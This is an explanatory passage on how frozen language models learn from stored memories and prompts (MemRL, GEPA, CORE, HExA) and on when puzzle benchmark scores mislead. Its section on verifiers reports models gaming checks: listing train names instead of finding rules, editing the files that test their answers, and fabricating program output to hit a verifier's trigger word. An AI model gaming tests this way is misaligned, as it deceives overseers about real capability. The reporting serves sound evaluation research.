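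Each update moves a memory's Q 30% of the way to the latest result. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as −1, a memory that goes through two successes and then a failure has a Q of 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.06. Q therefore never settles completely, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues show that its long-run variance is at most 0.3 / (2 − 0.3), or about 18%, of the variance of the rewards. If the model succeeds half the time with a memory in the prompt, Q can keep fluctuating around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.42.

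Memories of failures can also be useful. On a set of operating-system tasks, one memory described a failed attempt to change a settings file with a command that skipped lines marked as comments. The program retrieved this memory 19 times, and the model succeeded every time. About 12% of the memories with the highest Q values came from failed attempts.

However, Q measures how often the model succeeded with a memory in the prompt, not how much the memory helped. On an easy task, any memory gets a high score. In another of the paper's examples, a reflection attributes a failure to commands running successfully without printing anything. This diagnosis is hardly useful, yet the model succeeded on 44 of the 48 tasks for which the program retrieved this reflection. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that when several memories share a prompt, the method can't determine which of them to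 credit.

A memory can also store answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many subjects, Qwen3-235B went from 15.0% to 53.1% when it used memories that Gemini 3 Pro had built up. Zhang, Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that the memories hold problem-solving patterns that any model can use. But they held out no questions from this exam, so the memories probably contained solutions to the test questions. They also attribute much of the gain to memorising specific solutions over repeated attempts. Newly generated puzzles avoid this problem and are similar enough to one another for retrieval to find something relevant.

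### GEPA: one improved prompt

GEPA stores what it learns in the instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a short prompt and set some of the training problems aside for validation. One learning step works like this:

1. GEPA picks one of the prompts it has so far.
2. The model attempts a small batch of training problems with that prompt.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts, the scores and any written feedback from the verifier, and rewrites the prompt.
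4. The model attempts the same batch with the new prompt. GEPA discards the new prompt unless the average score has improved.
5. GEPA tests a prompt that passes on the validation problems and adds it to the pool.

When the budget of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation problems.

The written feedback can be as specific as the location of an illegal move in Tower of Hanoi, and the rewritten prompts can become very detailed. In one of the paper's examples, the starting prompt for a search system is one sentence asking for a query. The final prompt is about a page long and explains, among other things, that the query should target information missing from the first search instead of rewording the question.

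In step 1, GEPA doesn't always pick the prompt with the best average. Suppose three prompts have these scores on four validation puzzles:

| Prompt | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 | Puzzle 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

GEPA drops prompt C, because A does at least as well on every puzzle and better on one. It keeps B, the only prompt that solves puzzle 4. A is the best prompt on three puzzles and B on one, so GEPA picks A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. A method that always revised the leading prompt would never build on what B gets right. On one task in the paper's comparison, such a method stalled after one improvement.

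GEPA uses most of its attempts for validation. With Qwen3 8B, the total budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 attempts per task, but GEPA needed only 79 to 737 attempts at training problems to reach its best prompts. Its main limitation for puzzles is that every instance gets the same prompt text, so advice that helps with one type of matchstick problem is also included for all the others.

### CORE: short insights

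CORE stores insights, short pieces of advice that the model writes by comparing a failed attempt with a successful one. For example, one insight for matchstick puzzles is that a minus sign can be turned into a second equals sign, and one for Tower of Hanoi is to simulate every move before answering.

Before any learning, the model attempts each training problem ten times. The share it solves is the baseline b for that problem. CORE then judges every later attempt by its utility, the reward minus the baseline:

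U = r − b.

If the model normally solves a puzzle 90% of the time, a success has a utility of 0.1 and a failure −0.9. If the rate is 10%, a success has a utility of 0.9 and a failure −0.1. This deals with MemRL's problem on easy tasks, because advice that doesn't change the model's success rate has an average utility of 0 on any puzzle.

CORE learns only from failures, so it samples each problem with a weight of 1 minus the model's accuracy on it so far, including baseline attempts. If the model solved a puzzle in 3 of 10 baseline attempts and then failed it twice in training, its accuracy is 3/12, or 25%, and the puzzle's weight is 0.75. A puzzle it solved in 9 of 10 attempts has a weight of 0.1. CORE also mixes in some uniform sampling so that every problem can still be chosen.

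**Retrieving insights.** CORE finds the training problems most similar to the chosen one and looks up how each insight did on them. If the model used an insight N times on a similar problem with an average utility of Ū, the estimated usefulness is

Û = Σ (N × Ū) / (Σ N + λ),

where the sums run over the similar problems on which the model used the insight. The constant λ pulls the estimate towards 0 when there are few observations. During training, CORE adds an exploration bonus for insights it has rarely retrieved:

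score = Û + β × √(ln(T + 1) / (G + 1)).

Here G is the number of times CORE has retrieved this insight, T is the total number of retrievals across all insights, and β sets the size of the bonus. CORE puts the 25 highest-scoring insights in the prompt.

The next table compares a new insight with an older one, using made-up numbers with λ = 1, β = 0.1 and T = 1,000. CORE has never retrieved the new insight and has retrieved the older one 49 times.

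| | New insight | Older insight |
|---|---|---|
| Record on similar problems | One use with a utility of 0.7 | Eight uses averaging 0.5 on one problem, two averaging 0.2 on another |
| Estimated usefulness | 0.7 / (1 + 1) = 0.35 | (4 + 0.4) / (10 + 1) = 0.40 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.1 × √(6.91 / 1) = 0.26 | 0.1 × √(6.91 / 50) = 0.04 |
| Score during training | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Score in the final test | 0.35 | 0.40 |

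During training, a bonus ranks the new insight above the older one so that CORE can check whether it works. The final test has no bonus, so the older insight ranks higher.

**Updating.** The model attempts the problem with the retrieved insights, and the verifier scores the answer. CORE then updates the average utility of each insight in the prompt to include this attempt. If the model succeeded, the step ends here.

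If the model fails, CORE compares the failed attempt with a successful attempt at the most similar problem, which can be the same problem. If there are several successful attempts at that problem, it picks the one whose reasoning is closest to the failed attempt. The same frozen model then reads both attempts and proposes a few insights that could explain the difference. Similarity matters because two attempts with little in common would differ in too many ways, making it hard to tell why one failed. If CORE has no successful attempts yet, it skips this step.

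**Testing.** The model attempts the failed problem again with one proposed insight in the prompt and no others. CORE admits the insight if the success rate in this test, â, is high enough:

â > b + δ,

where δ is a safety margin. It discards the other proposals.

Suppose the baseline for a puzzle is 0.3 and the model fails it. Every insight in the prompt gets a utility of −0.3 for that attempt. If the model then solves the puzzle with a new insight, the success rate in the test is 1. This is above the baseline, so CORE admits the insight with a starting utility of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, as in the table.

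For the final test, CORE freezes its memory. It only retrieves insights, without adding new ones or updating their scores.

### How a useless insight gets in

Nasvytis and colleagues ran the admission test only once per insight and set the margin to 0, so CORE admits a proposed insight whenever the model solves the puzzle with it on that one attempt. A useless insight leaves the model's chance of success at b, so it passes with probability b. If the model solves a puzzle half the time and proposes three useless insights for it, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

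The test can also reject good advice. An insight that raises the chance of success from 10% to 40% is very useful, but it fails the test 60% of the time, and CORE then discards it.

CORE's sampling helps because it favours puzzles with a low b, where useless insights rarely pass. A stricter test would help more. If the model attempted a puzzle it solves half the time five times per insight, and CORE used a margin of 0.2, an insight would need at least four successes to pass. A useless insight would pass 19% of the time, while one that raises the chance of success to 80% would pass 74% of the time. This test would require five times as many attempts per proposed insight.

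Later utility updates can correct some of these mistakes. A useless insight admitted on the half-solved puzzle starts with a utility of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, although its true value is 0. If the model's next three attempts at the puzzle with this insight are a failure, a success and a failure, their utilities are −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the insight's average goes from 0.5 to 0, then 0.17, then back to 0. With more results, the lucky first result counts for less, and the insight drops down the ranking. CORE never deletes it, but the model no longer receives it once 25 others score higher.

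This correction is incomplete because all 25 insights in a prompt get the same utility. If the good ones raise the success rate from 50% to 80%, a useless one in the same prompts also averages a utility of 0.3. CORE can tell them apart only when they appear in different combinations. While the memory holds 25 insights or fewer, every prompt includes all of them, so later updates can't separate them. The admission test evaluates each insight alone, but it runs only once, while the updates draw on many attempts.

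Nasvytis and colleagues report that insights with non-negative utility made up more than 91% of the weighted total on every task. This suggests that most insights are at least harmless, but shared credit and lucky admissions would also raise the utility scores. CORE gained less when it ignored these scores and retrieved insights by similarity alone, which is stronger evidence that the scores are informative.

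At the end of training, the memory's average size ranged from 65 insights for MathGAP to 143 for matchstick arithmetic. The 25 insights in a prompt were between a sixth and two-fifths of what CORE had learned. Each insight was under 40 tokens long, so a few useless ones took up little space.

### HExA: a bank of skills and mistakes

Chandra and colleagues designed HExA for tasks in which the model can run experiments before it answers. It has three parts:

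- The **actor** is the frozen model that attempts the tasks.
- The **evolver** is a language model that turns the attempts into a bank of skills and mistakes.
- The **retriever** is a program that picks entries from the bank for the actor's prompt.

In each round, the retriever picks the highest-scoring skills and mistakes for that type of task, and the actor uses them to attempt a batch of new instances. Each attempt gets a reward between −1 and 1, which in the physics experiments depends on both success and speed. The evolver then reads the old bank, the new attempts and their rewards, and writes an updated bank. It can add, merge, refine or remove entries, but must keep the bank within a size limit. The actor uses the new bank for the next batch, so what the model has learned affects what evidence it collects.

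A skill has a title, a principle, a condition for using it and a score that depends on the average reward of the attempts the skill came from. A mistake has a recurring failure, its likely cause and a correction. The evolver can also save a good step from an attempt that failed overall.

In one of the physics puzzles, the model has to drop a ball onto a catapult so that another ball lands on a target. The bank's default advice was to drop the ball from a height of −0.5 (in the simulator's coordinates) and raise it if the throw went too far. On one new instance, the target was at 3.50 and the thrown ball landed at 4.78. The model raised the drop to 0, and the thrown ball landed at −0.92, behind the catapult. According to another skill, such a jump means the landing point doesn't change smoothly with height, and a third skill was to try the midpoint between the two heights. At −0.25, the thrown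 ball landed at 3.29, which was close enough.

The retriever doesn't compare the new instance with earlier ones, so every instance in a round gets the same entries. In this respect the bank is more like GEPA's prompt than CORE's memory. Unlike CORE, HExA also doesn't test new entries one at a time, so a bad entry is caught only if it shows up in the rewards of later attempts or the evolver identifies it.

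The scores carry some information about which skills help. On one physics puzzle, removing the two highest-scoring skills lowered the success rate from 76.7% to 65.3%, while removing the two lowest left it unchanged. Chandra and colleagues also used HExA on the four reasoning tasks, but they note that these tasks don't support experiments like the catapult drops, so the skill bank can only draw on attempts at the puzzles themselves.

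### When rewriting a memory makes it worse

Repeatedly rewriting a memory can destroy its usefulness. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied consolidation, in which a language model keeps merging new attempts into a set of general lessons. Scores typically rose at first and then fell, sometimes below the score with no memory.

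The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 on 19 generated puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. Without a memory, it solved all 19. They then had it update a memory after each puzzle, with the correct solution available. After ten rounds through the same puzzles, it solved 52.6% of them. (The abstract gives its failure rate as 54%, but the results in the paper show that it still solved about half.) When the model instead wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one.

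The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. They repeated the test ten times on a wider set of 33 puzzles that the model could solve without a memory:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round | 55.1% | 22 |
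| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

A loss of 20 points is smaller than the headline result but still large, especially since the memory came from correct solutions.

In another test, a coding agent could inspect, change or delete anything in its own memory. The table shows its accuracy on the same kind of puzzle with four models.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
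| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best score is the highest of several measurements, so chance alone would produce some decline from it. Comparing the final score with the score without memory is safer. By that measure, two models ended up worse, one ended up the same and Claude Sonnet 5 was still ahead.

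Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe three ways the lessons go wrong. The model can merge puzzles that don't belong together. It can drop the conditions under which a lesson applies, so advice for one task misleads it on another. If it is given only one kind of puzzle, its lessons can fit the examples too closely and fail on simple variations.

To see which part of the updating does the damage, they restricted what the model could do to its memory and measured accuracy after 400 steps:

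| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw attempts and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Banning rewriting and deletion raised accuracy by 7 points, and hiding the old lessons as well raised it by another 20. The table therefore doesn't clearly support the paper's claim that rewriting is the most damaging step. Mistakes in old lessons seem to carry over into new ones even when the old text stays intact.

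The recommended remedy is to keep the raw attempts and write general lessons only when there is a good reason to. Models that could choose mostly kept raw attempts and wrote few lessons, and they generally did better than models that had to write lessons at every step.

The study didn't test MemRL, CORE or HExA, but their designs differ in how vulnerable they are to this problem. Episodic retrieval never rewrites anything. MemRL adds new summaries and changes only the scores of old ones. GEPA rewrites its prompt, but tests each new version and keeps earlier ones to fall back on.

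HExA is the most exposed to this problem, since its evolver rewrites the whole bank after every round. Chandra and colleagues found that updating the old bank worked better than rebuilding it from the latest attempts, and HExA did better than episodic retrieval in their tests. But their catapult bank went through only 17 rounds, so these results don't show what would happen after hundreds.

Nasvytis and colleagues cite the instability as a reason to be selective about when a model writes lessons and what it writes them from. CORE writes lessons only after a failure, compares only two attempts at a time and doesn't reword insights once they are in its memory. They trained it on one task at a time, for about 2,000 attempts, so it's unclear whether its memory would stay useful over a longer run or a mixture of tasks.

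## When do scores on these puzzles mislead?

A puzzle score misleads when the verifier accepts wrong answers, when the model has seen the solution before, or when readers take the score as a measure of reasoning in general. Its meaning also depends on whether the model could run code. Scores for methods that learn from feedback can mislead too, because most of their results come from exact, instant verifiers, which many real tasks lack.

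### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,000 generated puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Because a correct rule can be written in many ways, the usual verifier applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks that every label comes out right, instead of comparing the rule with a stored answer.

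Some models passed this check without finding a rule. They listed the eastbound trains by name, which gives the right labels for this puzzle but doesn't help label any other train. To catch this, Helff and colleagues also applied each answer to a copy of the puzzle that differed only in the names of the trains and cars. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of the old names doesn't.

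The table covers the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column adds the lists to the real rules.

| Model | Found a real rule | Passed with a list of names | Would pass the usual verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 puzzle | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 puzzles | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 puzzles | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 puzzles | 1% |

The usual verifier would have ranked GPT-5 nano, which found almost no rules, well above GPT-5.

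Helff and colleagues describe the behaviour as specific to models trained on verifiable rewards. No model without such training showed it, but neither did GPT-5 mini at low effort or two versions of OLMo 3, which had that training. The researchers also had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and one with the stricter verifier, which uses the renamed copy. With the usual verifier, the training score diverged from the stricter score after about 250 steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the stricter verifier, there was almost no gap.

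A model with access to the verifier can also tamper with it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used an arithmetic game in which the model could edit the files that tested its answer. They kept a second, exact verifier out of training to measure how often the model solved the puzzle. With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to pass the test without solving the puzzle. More did so when they were first trained to imitate about 15,600 solutions, 1.2% of which were cheats. One of these models, Qwen2.5 7B, cheated in 96% of its final attempts.

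The verifiers for Tower of Hanoi, ZebraLogic and MathGAP check complete answers exactly, which leaves less room for misleading scores, but a program still has to find the answer in the model's text. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested loose and strict verifiers on the same deliberately wrong answers before any training. A loose arithmetic verifier that took the first number in the text accepted 83% of them. If the correct answer to a MathGAP problem were 19, this verifier would accept "It can't be 19, so Sam has 25 apples". Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the rate to 23%, and a tighter numerical comparison cut it to zero.

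Ray warns that a verifier can also be too strict and reject valid formats. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based verifiers had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and the verifiers had rejected them mostly because of language, formatting or notation.

### Why the pattern of errors matters

A model can learn to exploit a verifier's mistakes if the mistakes follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on generated sums with decimals and deliberately introduced errors into the verifier. With an exact verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

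| Planted error | Effect on real accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejecting correct answers in one common format | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepting answers close to the right number | Stopped rising too early |
| Accepting any answer with the word "Certainly" | Stopped rising too early |
| Accepting any answer with the word "python" | Fell almost to zero |

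The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned different behaviors along with them. A model that opened with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, but a model that opened with "python" had learned to write code and then make up its output. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637, it wrote a suitable program but gave its output as about −33.05.

The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much its errors harmed the model. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right number, rather than both, the verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the model ended up worse. The one-sided errors probably taught the model to guess too high or too low.

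Switching to the exact verifier for one training step in ten mostly fixed the runs that had stopped improving, though the "python" run needed it every second step. The models usually still used the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the flawed verifier accepted nearly all their answers. A rising training score is therefore weak evidence of learning unless someone also checks a sample of answers exactly.

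### Published puzzles

Tower of Hanoi and the original zebra riddle appear with their solutions on many websites, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. GPT-4o's accuracy on one famous riddle fell to chance when Beyer and Reed replaced its categories. Recall may also distort comparisons between puzzles. In the Apple study by Shojaee and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made about 100 correct moves on the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi, but only about four on a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. They suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. But River Crossing also requires search, while Tower of Hanoi follows a fixed rule, so either difference could explain the result.

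A test for recall should change the puzzle's surface and keep its difficulty the same, for example by shuffling the disk numbers or renaming the drinks and hobbies. A Tower of Hanoi generator can also vary the start and goal positions. Eight disks have 6,561 legal arrangements, so the standard puzzle is one of about 43 million pairs of different start and goal positions, and the same simulator can check them all. But the other puzzles have solutions of different lengths and often require more planning than the standard one, so a lower score on them wouldn't prove that the model had memorised it.

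Scores on a fixed set of puzzles can also become misleading over time, as models train on those puzzles. ZebraLogic's generator can produce new puzzles, but its leaderboard uses the same 1,000, and researchers already train models on ZebraLogic puzzles. A tester can generate a new set with the same settings and compare a model's scores on the two sets. If the model solves about 90% of both, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points between 1,000 old puzzles and 1,000 new ones. A larger drop on the new puzzles would suggest that the model had seen the old ones.

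Contamination can also favour one model over another on the same test. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% of the MATH-500 questions from their opening words, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6%. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one family of models, on problems published after the models' training data ends.

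### With and without code

A short program can solve any of the three puzzles. Tower of Hanoi takes a few lines of code, a solver such as Z3 can complete a logic grid once the clues are written as constraints, and a MathGAP problem is a handful of additions and subtractions once the sentences are translated into arithmetic. A score therefore depends heavily on whether the model may run code.

Shojaee and colleagues barred code because they wanted to test reasoning, and models have probably seen programs for these puzzles in training. They compare this to a mathematics exam in which a student objects to integrating by hand because software can do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to test the student's understanding. They also argue that a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps can't be expected to write complex code or coordinate several tools.

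The comparison works less well for long puzzles. Listing the 1,023 moves for a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi is more like taking an exam with a thousand routine integrals and getting no marks unless every answer is correct. A student who could write a correct program to solve the integrals would arguably show a better understanding of the method than one who solved them all by hand.

Some evidence also counts against the claim about writing code. In Lawsen's trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a working program for 15 disks, although it couldn't reliably list the moves for 8. That program is in many textbooks, so the model could have recalled it. This objection applies less to Skaisgiris and colleagues' work on ZebraLogic, because the model had to translate the clues of each new puzzle before a solver could finish it.

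| Benchmark | What a score without code measures | What a score with code measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Carrying out a long procedure without a slip | Knowing or working out the method |
| ZebraLogic | Reading the clues and combining them | Translating each clue correctly |
| MathGAP | Keeping track of amounts and calculating | Turning sentences into the right equations |

If a model writes code but can't run it, as in Egashira and colleagues' sums, it has to predict the output, so its score belongs in the middle column. The last column is usually more relevant to practical work, which people do with software. The middle column is more useful for estimating how long a model can reason in its own text before it makes a mistake, which matters for problems that no ready-made program solves. Shojaee and colleagues also accept that tools become valuable when the program isn't already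 known and the model has to work it out. A report of a puzzle score should state which setting it used and ideally give both scores.

### From puzzles to reasoning in general

Lin and colleagues report that ZebraLogic ranks models much as math and coding tests do, which is some evidence that the puzzles measure a broader ability. But any two reasoning tests would probably agree somewhat on models ranging from small chat models to o1, because the strongest models have had more and better training of every kind.

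Puzzle scores can stop agreeing with scores in other subjects once developers train on the puzzles, because that training raises puzzle scores far more. A puzzle score is therefore a better guide to a model's wider ability if the model hasn't practised the puzzle. For example, the small Qwen3 4B solved twice as many ZebraLogic puzzles as Llama-3.1-405B, but that doesn't show it is twice as good at anything else.

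Shojaee and colleagues call their puzzles a "narrow slice of reasoning tasks" that may not represent real-world problems or those that depend on knowledge. They add that a simulator can check every step of a puzzle, which may be impossible in less structured fields. Yet they suggest that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Results from four puzzles, one of which included unsolvable cases in its first version, can't support a conclusion that broad if the puzzles are a narrow slice.

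In October 2026, 16 months after the Apple paper, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof. That result should have been out of reach if the 2025 collapses had revealed a general barrier to reasoning.

The refutation doesn't show that the same systems could write out 4,095 Tower of Hanoi moves without a mistake. A proof has to be right only once, and a proof-checking program can reject any number of failed attempts before that. A puzzle score is usually the average of single, uncorrected attempts. In ZebraLogic, GPT-4o's score more than doubled when a puzzle counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was right, so allowing repeated attempts can by itself raise scores a lot.

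In tests by Utsho and colleagues, strong models from 2026 still lost accuracy abruptly as puzzles grew. A model can therefore be good enough to settle open questions in mathematics and still make mistakes in long routine work. A low score on a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle is good evidence that a model makes such mistakes, but poor evidence that it can't settle open questions.

### Learning from noisy or missing feedback

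Most tasks outside mathematics, code and puzzles have no exact verifier. Random mistakes are the easiest case to analyse. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right ones at rate d. A wrong answer then earns a on average and a right one earns 1 − d, so the useful difference between them is

J = 1 − a − d.

With an exact verifier, J is 1. If the verifier gives the opposite verdict 40% of the time, J is 0.2, and learning should be slower but still possible. At 50%, J is 0 and the rewards carry no information.

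In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5 7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. It learned nothing when 50% of the rewards were flipped. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4, so the formula isn't a reliable guide for every model.

A small loss from noisy rewards can also mean that the model had little to learn from the training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a coding score of 0.892 when the verifier made each kind of mistake 5% of the time, and 0.781 when it made each 50% of the time. In the second case the rewards carried no information about correctness, so the model must have reached 0.781 through its existing ability and perhaps by learning the answer format. The more accurate rewards added only about 0.11. These are peak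 scores, mostly from single runs.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a more realistic kind of error, using ZebraLogic without its full verifier. The partial verifier checked only that a grid had the right format and used permitted values, not whether it fit the clues. Every answer it rejected was wrong, but before training, so were 73% of the answers it accepted from Qwen3 4B and 77.5% of those from Qwen3 8B.

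Their method, NOPO, therefore learns only from rejections, by making rejected answers less likely. It weights each group of attempts by the share that passed. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the weight is a quarter. If none pass, the weight is zero, because the model would learn what to avoid without any sign of what to do instead. The table shows the share of ZebraLogic puzzles that the models solved at least once in 16 attempts.

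| Model | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.3% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.3% | 60.6% | 66.3% |

The scores are all multiples of 1/160, so the test probably had 160 puzzles, and NOPO's lead over GRPO is eight or nine puzzles.

Changing the number of attempts can reverse a comparison like this. On a set of programming problems, GRPO raised Qwen3 4B's success on a single attempt from 25.0% to 37.2%, while NOPO raised it to 26.9%. With 512 attempts, NOPO solved 67.0% of the problems at least once and GRPO solved 48.5%, less than the untrained model's 51.1%. But picking a correct answer out of the 512 attempts requires the full verifier, which the method assumes is missing.

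Other methods use no verifier. One rewards whichever answer most attempts in a group gave. In one of the studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, only 37% of these majority answers were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most of the other attempts were also wrong and correctly received no reward. This method can help on small sets of problems but eventually fails in longer training. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the training score kept rising. In another study, obtaining the correct answers to 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they picked them at random.

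Methods that don't change the model's weights have the same problem when another model judges the attempts. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes a system that stores short lessons from an agent's past tasks and uses a language model to judge whether each task succeeded. The judge was right 72.7% of the time. In simulations, the system performed similarly with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, and best with a perfect judge.

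A judge with that accuracy can still mislabel many failures as successes when most attempts fail. If an agent succeeds at a quarter of its tasks, a judge that is right 72.7% of the time correctly labels 18% of all tasks as successes and wrongly labels another 20% as successes, so more than half of the "successes" are failures. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) found a similar share when it tested ReasoningBank on web shopping tasks. Of the entries labeled as successes, 52.9% came from failed attempts with a Gemini model and 59.5% with a GPT model.

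Nasvytis and colleagues list CORE's need for verifiable rewards as a limitation, and a calculation for Tower of Hanoi shows why. Before learning, gpt-oss-120b solves 17.9% of the puzzles. If a verifier also accepted a fifth of the wrong answers, it would accept 34% of all attempts, and nearly half of those would be wrong. CORE would then often learn by comparing one failed attempt with another, and a useless insight would pass the admission test about twice as often as with an accurate verifier.

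In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small language model learned over 14 days from a user's reactions to its attempts. A separate, frozen model read the reactions and judged about 83% of them correctly. On the last day, the learner averaged 39.7, while a version that got exact marks averaged 62.0. With five runs of each, the gap is significant in a rank test (p = 0.01) but not in a t-test. The learner may have scored lower mainly because it got so few lessons, at most 7 per run compared with at least 247 for the other version.
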